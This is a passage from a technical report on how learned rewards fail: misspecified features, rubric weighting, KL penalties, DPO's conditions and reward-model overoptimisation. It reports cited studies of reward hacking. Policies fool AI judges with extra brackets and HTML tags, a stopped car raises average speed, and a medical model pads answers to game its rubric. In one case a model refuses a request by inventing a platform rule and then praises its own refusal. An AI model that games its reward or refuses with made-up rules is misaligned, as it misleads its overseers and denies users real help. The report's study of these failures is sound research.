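Without such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. But few developers could write down what an evaluator believes about everything that might have happened but isn't shown in a log. Showing evaluators more of the work, at least for some comparisons, seems more practical than modelling their beliefs about what they can't see.

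### Judging prospects instead of results

People who compare two pieces of behaviour often consider what will probably happen next, but the standard formula treats their preference as a judgement of the rewards so far. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes the taste but wants to be healthy, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

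Their main example has three states, which we can picture as a shoe shop. In the waiting state, worth 0 per step, the shopper doesn't need shoes, and each attempt to start a sale has a 1 per cent chance of success. Success leads to foot measuring, a nuisance worth −1. The assistant can then keep measuring or fetch a shoe that fits, which is worth 100 and sends the shopper back to waiting. The best policy always tries to move to the next state, and it earns 0.97 per step on average.

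Now suppose the learned reward for measuring is 5 instead of −1, because the shopper associates measuring with getting good shoes. An assistant that moves on as before earns about 1.03 per step in learned reward, while one that keeps measuring the same feet forever earns 5. The second assistant's true return is −1 per step, the worst possible. Any learned reward for measuring above 0.99 is enough to make measuring forever score higher than moving on.

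Comparisons can produce much larger errors than that. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people judge a short clip by its rewards before the final state plus the value of that state, which is the reward they expect from there on. If both clips start in the same state and last one step, the rewards before the final state cancel out. People then compare only the values of the final states, so the fitted reward equals each state's value plus a constant. In the shoe shop, setting waiting to 0 gives the fitting shoe 99.0 and measuring 97.1. Longer clips would produce a mixture of reward and value.

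Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key to finish the first level. In a 2018 study, an agent with a reward learned from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting learned reward indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues expect this failure where a valuable goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy to repeat. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they say their formal definition is probably too strict for real cases.

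The failure also depends on how people judge their options. If they rate an action by how much worse it is than the best available one, a learned reward that captures this difference exactly leaves the best policies unchanged. But Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the difference.

A labeller who rates a language model's advice before anyone has acted on it is also judging how well it is likely to turn out. But the model cannot repeatedly collect the reward for a promising step in a single exchange, so the danger is greater for agents that earn learned rewards at many points in a long task.

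### When the order of responses is enough

Errors in the size of the scores are harmless when only the order of the scores affects the result. Only the order matters when a system generates several complete responses and outputs the one with the highest score, since any scores in the same order lead to the same choice. The same is true when training maximises the score of single responses without a penalty or other constraint.

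The scores still have to put the responses in the right order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this order matches the order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each, and a mild technical condition holds. Ordinary random noise often meets these conditions, but the mild majority and strong minority do not. Relative to the average gap between A and B, the majority deviates by 4.4 towards A and the minority by 6.6 towards B, and the theorem's conditions rule out such lopsided deviations.

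When rewards add up over time, ranking the states correctly may not be enough. If the learned reward for a fitting shoe were 0.5 instead of 100, the three states would still be in the correct order, but fetching the shoe would no longer make up for the nuisance of measuring, so the assistant would wait forever.

A KL penalty also makes the distances matter. Raheja and Pochhi give the best policy under the penalty, which in this report's notation is

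π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ)

Doubling every score keeps the order the same but affects the policy in the same way as halving the penalty weight λ. When λ is small, the penalised policy can favour an answer by a much larger margin than the slim majority that preferred it.

Munos and colleagues show that, under a constraint, the policy with the highest expected score may not be the one people prefer, even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose three responses have scores of 0, ln 9 and ln 2, and the policy must give the first exactly twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two in that proportion gives an expected score of ln 9 / 3, or 0.73. Always giving the third response scores only 0.69, yet people prefer it to the mixture 50.5 per cent of the time.

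## What does a weighted sum of features leave out?

A learner with a perfect model of how people choose can still infer the wrong reward if it considers only rewards of the wrong form. The oldest form in reward learning is a weighted sum of features, which can fail for three reasons. The sum may omit a feature that people care about. Its weights fix the trade-offs between features, but people's trade-offs change with how much of each feature they already have. Finally, some goals, such as never risking an injury to save money, cannot be expressed as any kind of sum.

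### Why researchers chose weighted sums

In a small problem, a learner can look for a separate reward for every state. It can't do this when there are infinitely many states, so for those problems *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* approximates the reward by a weighted sum of features. The sum also simplifies the search, because the requirement that the expert's behaviour earn more than a given alternative becomes a linear inequality in the weights. As The Gradient explains, finding the weights that maximise the expert's advantage over the alternatives is then a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

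Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng could drive, but in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* they doubted that they could write down how a good driver trades off speed, following distance and lane changes, so they used demonstrations instead of specifying the trade-offs by hand. In one of their experiments, 64 features described the rewards on a grid of 16,384 squares. The number of demonstrations their theory requires depends on the number of features, not the number of squares.

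### What matching the averages guarantees

With a weighted sum, a learner can do about as well as an expert without finding out what the expert wants. Let φ(s) be the list of features in state s, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let w be the true weights, so that the reward is w·φ(s). A policy's expected return is then

E[Σ_t γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w · E[Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t)] = w · μ(π)

Here μ(π) lists the average discounted total of each feature under the policy. The weights can move outside the average because they are the same in every state. If the learner finds a policy whose totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, then

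|w·μ(π) − w·μ(π_expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(π_expert)‖ ≤ ε

The last step requires ‖w‖ to be at most 1, which holds if the absolute values of the weights add up to no more than 1.

Suppose an expert's recommended shoes average 0.80 for cushioning and 0.30 for cheapness, and an assistant's average 0.77 and 0.34. The distance between these two pairs of averages is 0.05, so for any weights of the permitted size, the assistant's average reward is within 0.05 of the expert's. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give a simpler bound, the sum of the gaps, which is 0.07 here. This bound requires only that no single weight exceed 1 in size.

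The first line of the derivation fails if the true reward is not a weighted sum of the listed features. If the shopper also cares about colour, an assistant can match the expert on cushioning and cheapness while always recommending the wrong colour.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers rewards that are nearly weighted sums. If the true reward differs from the sum by at most δ in every state, the extra loss is at most proportional to δ, though the constant can be large. The difference can add up to δ/(1 − γ) for each of the two policies, the expert's and the learned one, so the extra loss could reach 2δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, that is 2, when the largest possible return is 100. This is reassuring, but a small average difference is not enough, because δ must cover the worst state, including states the expert never visits.

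### Dividing 100 units between two goods

Suppose a system divides 100 units of resources between two goods, a and b, and its reward counts only a. It will put everything it can into a. The harm depends on how people value the two goods together.

| a | b | True value if it is a + b | True value if it is ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 100 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 |
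| 99.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | 100 | −4.6 |

If a and b must add up to 100 and the true value is a + b, shifting from b to a loses nothing, because each extra unit of a makes up for a missing unit of b. If the true value is instead ln a + ln b, it falls from 7.8 at an even split to 0 when b reaches 0.01, and it keeps falling without limit as b approaches 0. The value of a shoe might behave this way if a is comfort and b is durability, since no amount of comfort makes up for a sole that comes off on the first day.

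Adding b to the list may not help. Suppose the true value is ln a + ln b, and the learner studies people who have 60 units of a and 40 of b. Another unit of b is worth about 1/40 and another unit of a about 1/60, so the learner gives b a weight 1.5 times as large. A system that maximises a + 1.5b then puts everything into b, which is just as disastrous. The weights are accurate only for small changes from the recorded split, and the system made a large one.

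A weighted sum would have been exactly right if the designer had listed ln a and ln b as the features. The error comes from the choice of features, not from adding them up, and to avoid it the designer has to know which nonlinear features to list.

Constant weights also commit everyone to the same trade-off. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) makes the related argument that training an AI system on one fixed weighting reduces its flexibility when its users' objectives are uncertain or varied. Building preferences into training can still be better if users would struggle to apply their own priorities to the system's output.

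### When an incomplete reward must end badly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when leaving something out of a reward is certain to be disastrous. In the paper's model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, which all compete for limited resources. A robot keeps changing the world to increase a reward that rises with some of these attributes and ignores at least one.

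If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the reward ignores will have fallen to its minimum, because otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute further in exchange for something that the reward counts.

This need not be bad, as the a + b column shows. The main theorem says when it is. Pick any level of utility, however terrible. The robot will eventually bring the person's utility down to that level or lower under two conditions:

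- For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one ignored attribute can fall far enough.

The logarithmic example meets the first condition if we treat ln a and ln b as the attributes. Neither can exceed ln 100, or 4.6, so a gain in one cannot make up for a very large fall in the other. The a + b example does not meet the condition. If negative amounts are possible, a million units of a and minus 999,900 units of b still add up to 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without compactness, some incomplete rewards are not guaranteed to lead to disaster.

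The second condition matters as much in practice. If a regulation keeps b at 10 or more, the logarithmic value cannot fall below 6.8.

Diminishing returns are the typical reason for compactness, and they can come from resource use as well as from values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, but the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, so each further unit of an attribute uses more resources than the last. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the reward includes only revenue and engagement, the recommender ends up with 7.07 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the reward included.

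They propose two remedies. If the robot keeps the ignored attributes unchanged, every gain in its reward is a real gain, but it would have to hold constant things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can update the reward regularly. In the logarithmic example, at a 90–10 split, a unit of b is worth nine times as much as a unit of a, so the person tells the robot to increase b and stops it as the split approaches 50–50. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. Combining the remedies leads to the best state if the person chooses the right pair of attributes to trade off in each round.

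Updating also requires the person to notice what the reward left out. That is plausible if b is visibly shrinking, but less so for something like community well-being, which, according to the paper, is extremely hard to measure. In their 2020 meta-review, NeurIPS reviewers asked how far the results apply to real systems. Real optimisation stops at some point, and the theorem does not quantify the damage done before then.

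### Nine imperfect rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used simulations to measure the damage misspecified rewards cause. They built nine proxy rewards for four tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They then trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and checked how they scored on the true reward.

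| What was wrong with the proxy | Example | Proxies | True reward fell as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong measure of the goal | Average speed instead of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five harmful cases, the fall was sudden. When the proxy was average speed, small networks let a car merge onto a motorway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway kept moving quickly, but the passengers in the stopped car never got to work.

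Wrong weights were usually less harmful than wrong features, although nine proxies are too few to establish a general rule. One apparently harmless case, in *Riverraid*, also became harmful with longer training. In another case, rewarding the *Riverraid* player for the wrong thing, surviving without shooting, still raised the real game score, because better pilots survived longer and passed more checkpoints.

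Pan and colleagues found that a positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward did not prevent reward hacking. Their experiments show that a proxy can look safe with a weaker agent and fail with a stronger one. The networks they used were tiny by present standards, so we can infer little about current models from the sizes at which behaviour changed.

### Absolute priorities and limits on risk

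Suppose people want an assistant never to risk an injury to get a better price. Even if a weighted sum gives each injury a weight of minus one million, the assistant will still accept a one-in-two-million chance of injury to gain one unit of value.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace this to an axiom of expected utility theory called continuity. Under this axiom, if you prefer a good shoe to a mediocre one and a mediocre one to an injury, then you find some gamble between the good shoe and the injury exactly as attractive as the mediocre shoe. Someone who rejects every such gamble, however small the risk, violates the axiom, and no single number can represent their preferences. Those preferences need a two-level reward, under which the agent compares policies by the probability of disaster and considers ordinary reward only to break ties.

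Few people would want this in a shop. Exact ties are rare, so the assistant would nearly always recommend the safest shoe, even if it was only slightly safer and cost far more. Setting a limit is often more sensible, for example by choosing the best-value shoe among those with a chance of injury below one in 10,000.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rules that rank policies by several rewards at once. They prove that a single ordinary reward function can reproduce such a ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of those rewards. Except in trivial cases, it therefore cannot express absolute priorities, minimum thresholds or rules that judge a policy by its worst-performing objective.

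Ordinary risk aversion is also a problem. Many people would prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no reward given step by step has totals that equal a curved function of another reward's totals in every possible history. Whether a gamble is worthwhile may depend on past winnings, but the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action.

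These theorems concern the ranking of all policies. Any single policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward. Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the others correctly.

Their result on risk does not apply if different histories never lead to the same state. They never do when a language model writes a single response, because the state contains all the text so far. A developer can therefore apply a logarithm to the score of a finished response. However, the logarithm does not limit how often a model gives dangerous answers, which depends on all of its responses together. Specialised algorithms exist for priorities, limits and risk, but they need the separate rewards rather than their sum.

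A single reward can also fail because a person has mistaken beliefs. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The person has confused the two, so any reward for pressing the switch they think is safe leads to the unsafe state. Rewarding the final state instead would avoid the problem in this example. The paper proposes asking the person questions to work out which states they wanted the robot to reach or avoid.

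### Noticing that a feature is missing

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for a robot to detect corrections that its features cannot explain. In the paper's example, a person pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but distance from the table is not among the robot's features.

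A robot that assumes a fixed β must attribute the push to some feature in its model, and will change the wrong weight. Bobu and colleagues' robot instead estimates β along with the weights. If some set of weights explains the push, β comes out high and the robot learns from it. If none does, β comes out low for every set of weights, and the push has little effect on the robot's estimate of what the person wants. The researchers applied the method to demonstrations and physical corrections, and tested it with people guiding a robot arm.

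For the shopper who chooses by colour, no weighting of cushioning, weight and price predicts the purchases, so the best estimate of β is low. The low β protects the learner from a false conclusion, but the learner cannot tell from β alone whether the shopper is careless or the catalogue is incomplete. If the red shoes are also the expensive ones, price predicts the purchases well, β stays high, and the learner confidently concludes that the shopper likes high prices.

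### Do learned features solve the problem?

The reward models used in RLHF still compute a weighted sum, but a neural network learns the features. It can learn features such as ln b, or the product of a and b, if they help predict the comparisons. The rates of exchange between the original quantities therefore no longer have to be constant.

Missing features are harder to fix. If labellers never see how long a shoe lasts, or if every shoe they compare lasts equally long, nothing in the data would lead the network to give durability the right weight.

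Reward hacking still occurs with learned rewards. Pan and colleagues list earlier examples, including an agent that learned to keep the ball going back and forth in the game *Pong* instead of winning the point. Training a model too hard on a learned reward for summaries produced summaries that people rated worse. Missing features may not explain all of these failures, since a network can also respond wrongly to features it has.

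A richer set of possible rewards also makes it harder to detect that the set is missing something. Bobu and colleagues warn that an expressive model can explain almost any single correction. The robot would need many varied corrections before it became clear that no one reward explained them all.

### Rubrics and the price of each criterion

Rubrics again use features that people can read. Suppose a rubric for a question about a swollen knee gives 5 points for telling the person to see a doctor and 1 point for each of ten easy tips. An answer that gives all ten tips but doesn't tell the person to see a doctor gets 10 points out of 15, while an answer that does so and gives four tips gets 9.

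*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports this kind of failure in Qwen3-4B, a small language model trained on weighted-sum medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, the kind of target it had trained on, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether an answer gets the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An AI judge did both sets of scoring. AI judges also preferred the untrained model in two other comparisons, where they saw the answers without any rubric. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

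The incentive was visible before training, in how the reward changed when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion forbade it.

To find out how much of the damage came from adding up the criteria, the researchers kept the wording of each criterion but put the criteria into groups that count only if every criterion is met. Suppose a group contains one hard criterion and two easy ones, each worth 1 point. A model meets the hard one 10 per cent of the time and each easy one 90 per cent of the time, independently. The table shows the expected gain from meeting one of the criteria 10 percentage points more often.

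| Criterion that improves | Gain under a sum | Gain when all three must hold |
|---|---|---|
| The hard one | 0.10 | 0.243 |
| One of the easy ones | 0.10 | 0.027 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers by 42 per cent did not help, so length alone did not cause the loss. The researchers' full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a clause that cancels the group's points if the answer fails seriously, for example by delaying urgent care. ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage of the original kind of criteria to 35.0.

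That is still well below the untrained model's 54.1 for appropriateness, so constant rates of exchange explain part of the damage but leave much of it unexplained. Results also varied by subject. In writing, both judges strongly preferred the model trained on a weighted sum, and in dialogue they preferred it less strongly. A weighted sum seems to work better where a good feature can make up for a bad one.

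*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates errors in the rubric from errors by the AI judge that applies it. With a weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly earned credit that three stronger judges unanimously rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Even with the strong judge, though, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria that reward including something, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined.

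Their results also suggest a weakness in grouping. The most common judging error, about a third of the cases, was giving credit for a criterion with several required parts when one was missing. Grouping creates more criteria of this kind, so it depends on a judge that checks every part.

Other recent methods change the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly varies which criteria count, so a model cannot rely on the same ones every time. This needs no new criteria, but it cannot penalise a fault the rubric doesn't cover. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria in response to the model's errors, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommended updating an incomplete reward. It preserves the original rubric's intended requirements, so it may still miss something nobody thought to require.

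## What does a KL penalty do, and does it stop reward hacking in practice?

The KL penalty is the usual safeguard against errors in a learned reward. The best policy under this penalty has an exact formula, which shows what kind of protection to expect.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − λ Σ_y π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The reward r(y) equals λ ln exp(r(y)/λ), so we can move it inside the logarithm:

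−λ Σ_y π(y) ln( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ)] )

The terms in square brackets are positive, but they do not usually add up to 1. Calling their sum Z and dividing each term by it gives a proper policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

If we now replace the square bracket with Z π*(y), the objective becomes

λ ln Z − λ KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

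In the first section's example, the reference policy recommended each of two shoes half the time, and the reward was 1 for the cushioned shoe and 0 for the cheap one. With λ = 1, the best policy recommends the cushioned shoe 73 per cent of the time and scores 0.62 on the objective, compared with 0.53 for recommending it 90 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1, the best policy recommends it 99.995 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann-rational shopper with β = 1 also chooses the cushioned shoe 73 per cent of the time. Whenever the reference policy gives all options equal probability, the best penalised policy is a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1/λ.

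Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/λ)

Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep the same relative odds as under the reference policy, however small λ is. A response that the reference policy never gives still has zero probability, even if its reward is very high.

### The reference policy as a prior

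Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/λ) is the evidence for each response, and π* is the posterior. Training with the penalty then means searching for the policy π closest to that posterior, as measured by KL(π, π*).

This reading gives a reason for a penalty even when the reward is perfect. Without one, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Someone who asked for gift ideas ten times would get the same idea each time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and list earlier work on translation, summarisation and code generation in which training on reward alone made text less fluent or less varied.

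The Bayesian view also separates two ways to fail. Either the posterior is the wrong target because the reward is wrong, or training doesn't get close to the posterior. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as λ. Another problem is that if rewards are evidence, unreliable ones should get less weight. The penalty instead divides every reward by the same λ, including rewards for unfamiliar responses on which the reward model's scores are little better than guesses.

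### A one-in-a-million output

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain bad output once in a million responses, and the reward model rates all other outputs equally. If it overrates the bad output by an amount Δ, the best penalised policy gives that output with probability

10⁻⁶ exp(Δ/λ) / (1 − 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁶ exp(Δ/λ))

| Overrating Δ | Probability of the bad output, λ = 0.1 | Probability of the bad output, λ = 0.2 |
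|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.015% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.015% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 0.18% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 2.2% |
| 3 | over 99.99% | 77% |

With λ = 0.1, an error of 0.5 is almost harmless, while an error of 2 makes the bad output nearly certain, because the penalty has an upper limit. A policy that always gives the bad output has a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, from the reference policy, so its penalty is 1.38 when λ = 0.1. Overrating the bad output by more than 1.38 adds more reward than the penalty subtracts.

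Doubling λ doubles that threshold, but it also holds back real improvements, because the formula treats deserved and mistaken rewards in the same way. Suppose one response earns a reward 1 higher than the others because it is truly better, and the reference policy gives it 1 per cent of the time. The best policy gives it 99.6 per cent of the time with λ = 0.1, but only 60 per cent of the time with λ = 0.2.

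The protection the penalty gives therefore depends on the size of the reward model's errors, which the penalty does not measure. To judge that protection, the developer would need to know the largest errors among the responses that training might find, not the average error.

### Direct preference optimisation and its conditions

The same formula is the basis of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler alternative to RLHF. Solving the formula for the reward gives

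r(y) = λ ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + λ ln Z

Nobody can readily calculate Z, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the term λ ln Z cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ [ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))]))

Developers can then adjust the policy directly to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, without having to generate new responses during training. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than a standard RLHF algorithm and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

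Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only under an assumption that developers had overlooked, which is that the best RLHF policy gives people's preferred response more often than the other one. By the odds formula, this requires

ln( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) + (r(A) − r(B))/λ > 0

where A is the response people prefer. The condition fails if the reference policy leans strongly enough towards B.

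For example, suppose the reference policy gives a misleading answer 99 times as often as an honest one, the honest answer's reward is higher by 1, and λ = 0.5. The odds of the honest answer rise from 1:99 to 7.4:99, so the best penalised policy still gives the misleading answer 93 per cent of the time. With λ below about 0.22, the honest answer would be more common.

The derivation of DPO above does not use this condition, although Yang and colleagues state that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if it holds for every pair in the data. With enough comparisons from people whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's best fit in this example is the same policy as RLHF's, which gives the honest answer 7 per cent of the time. Many people would expect either method to guarantee that the trained model favours the answers people favour, and that guarantee does depend on the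 condition. DPO rewards a policy for favouring the honest answer more than the reference policy did, and a policy can do that while still usually misleading people.

They also argue that DPO can get stuck in this state, because each comparison affects the policy less as the policy improves on the reference. In the example, the weight on a comparison where the honest answer is preferred starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.09 by the time the two answers are equally likely. Their remedy adds constraints that push the policy to rank the preferred response first. The original derivation is convenient partly because it doesn't account for the quality of the reference policy, but developers usually train a model because its current behaviour isn't good enough.

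### Stopping earlier on the same curve

Testing whether the penalty prevents reward hacking requires a measure of true reward, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained policies on the proxies and tracked the gold score.

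The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for reinforcement learning was close to

gold score = d (a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. If a is three times b, for instance, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 55 nats and is back at its starting value by about 403. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better results, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original work found no explicit law for the number of comparisons.

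Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, as if the researchers had stopped training sooner. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the gap between them widened. They tested this with one size of policy and one size of reward model, and warned that the result might be sensitive to other training settings.

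Stopping early can still prevent a lot of damage, but a developer has to know where the peak is to stop at the right point. Experimenters can find it with the gold model, but in ordinary training the developer would have to keep collecting human judgements.

DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge responses from policies trained with DPO and similar methods, and found that the formula above also fit their win rates well.

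Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar test with newer models. The large open-weight model gpt-oss-120b stood in for the humans, and the researchers trained smaller judges on its ratings. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge, setting λ to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. Measured by gpt-oss-120b's ratings, all five policies showed similar reward hacking.

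The size of the rewards may be part of the explanation, since the judge scored responses from 0 to 9. With λ = 0.1, switching entirely to a response with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ incurs a penalty of only 4.6, so if the judge overrated that response by five points, the gain would outweigh the penalty. This is only a rough guide, because the training algorithm rescales the scores within each group of responses.

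A rising gold score doesn't prove success, because a policy can fool the gold model. In the same study, some policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring also earned high scores from the gold model, gpt-oss-120b. One did so by refusing the request, inventing a platform rule that forbade it, and then adding a note that praised the refusal.

### Experiments where the penalty helped

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, found a large benefit. They trained a 1-billion-parameter language model to summarise Reddit posts, and a larger model judged its summaries against human ones. Before reinforcement learning, its summaries won 25.6 per cent of these comparisons.

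| Reward model | Win rate with a penalty | KL with a penalty | Win rate without | KL without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With the ordinary reward model, the policy did very badly once the penalty was removed. To make the pessimistic reward model, the researchers added a further round of training. At each step, they sampled up to 128 responses to a prompt, took the one the reward model scored highest, and trained the model to lower that score relative to a typical response. The reward model still had to predict the recorded human preferences, so it could not give everything a low score. With this reward model, the policy did better without a penalty, at a divergence of 114 nats from the reference policy. A large divergence is therefore not always a sign of reward hacking.

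On summaries, the best pessimistic result was only slightly better than the best ordinary one. The gap was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the researchers knew the true reward. The pessimistic method scored 98.3 on this task, and ordinary RLHF with a penalty scored 91.8. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes realizability, so it does not cover a reward model that cannot represent what people want.

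These results do not necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues. The unpenalised policy with the ordinary reward had moved 193 nats, and stopping it much earlier might have given a good result too.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader comparison. The first two rows of the table show win rates against reference answers to general instructions, and the other rows show accuracy on school mathematics problems.

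| Source of reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| AI judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Fixed rules | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
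| Fixed rules | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The AI judge was given the correct answer to each problem, but a policy could still fool it with extra brackets and new HTML tags. Without a KL penalty, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent. The penalty prevented this collapse. When fixed rules, which are much harder to fool, replaced the judge, the penalty made little difference to the larger model's accuracy and lowered the smaller model's by about eight percentage points.

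The first two rows are harder to explain if a penalty only stops training earlier. Those experiments already used early stopping, based on win rates on the training prompts, and the penalty still helped.

### Alternatives to a fixed penalty

The last column of the table shows gradient regularisation, a different way of restraining a policy. It penalises policies whose reward would change a lot if their parameters changed slightly. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often exploits narrow peaks, where the reward model scores one response far higher than similar ones, so a policy in a flatter region is more likely to be getting its reward for good responses. Their theory is for continuous actions rather than text, and they warn that the method could favour a mistake if the reward model overrates a broad range of responses.

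They also tested reference resets, in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference policy. According to the formula for the best policy, this should have the same effect as weakening the penalty. After the first round, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ). With that as the reference, the second round multiplies by exp(r(y)/λ) again, which gives π_ref(y) exp(2r(y)/λ), the same optimum as one round with half the penalty.

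In practice, resets did better for three of the four models. A summarising model with 1 billion parameters won 78.1 per cent of its comparisons when trained with resets, against 62.2 per cent with a carefully chosen fixed penalty, and no weaker penalty the researchers tried matched the resets. Two other models improved by about 8 and 16 points, and the fourth stayed about the same. The formula describes where training would end if it found the exact optimum. Real training only approximates that optimum, and the route it takes affects how much the policy exploits the reward.

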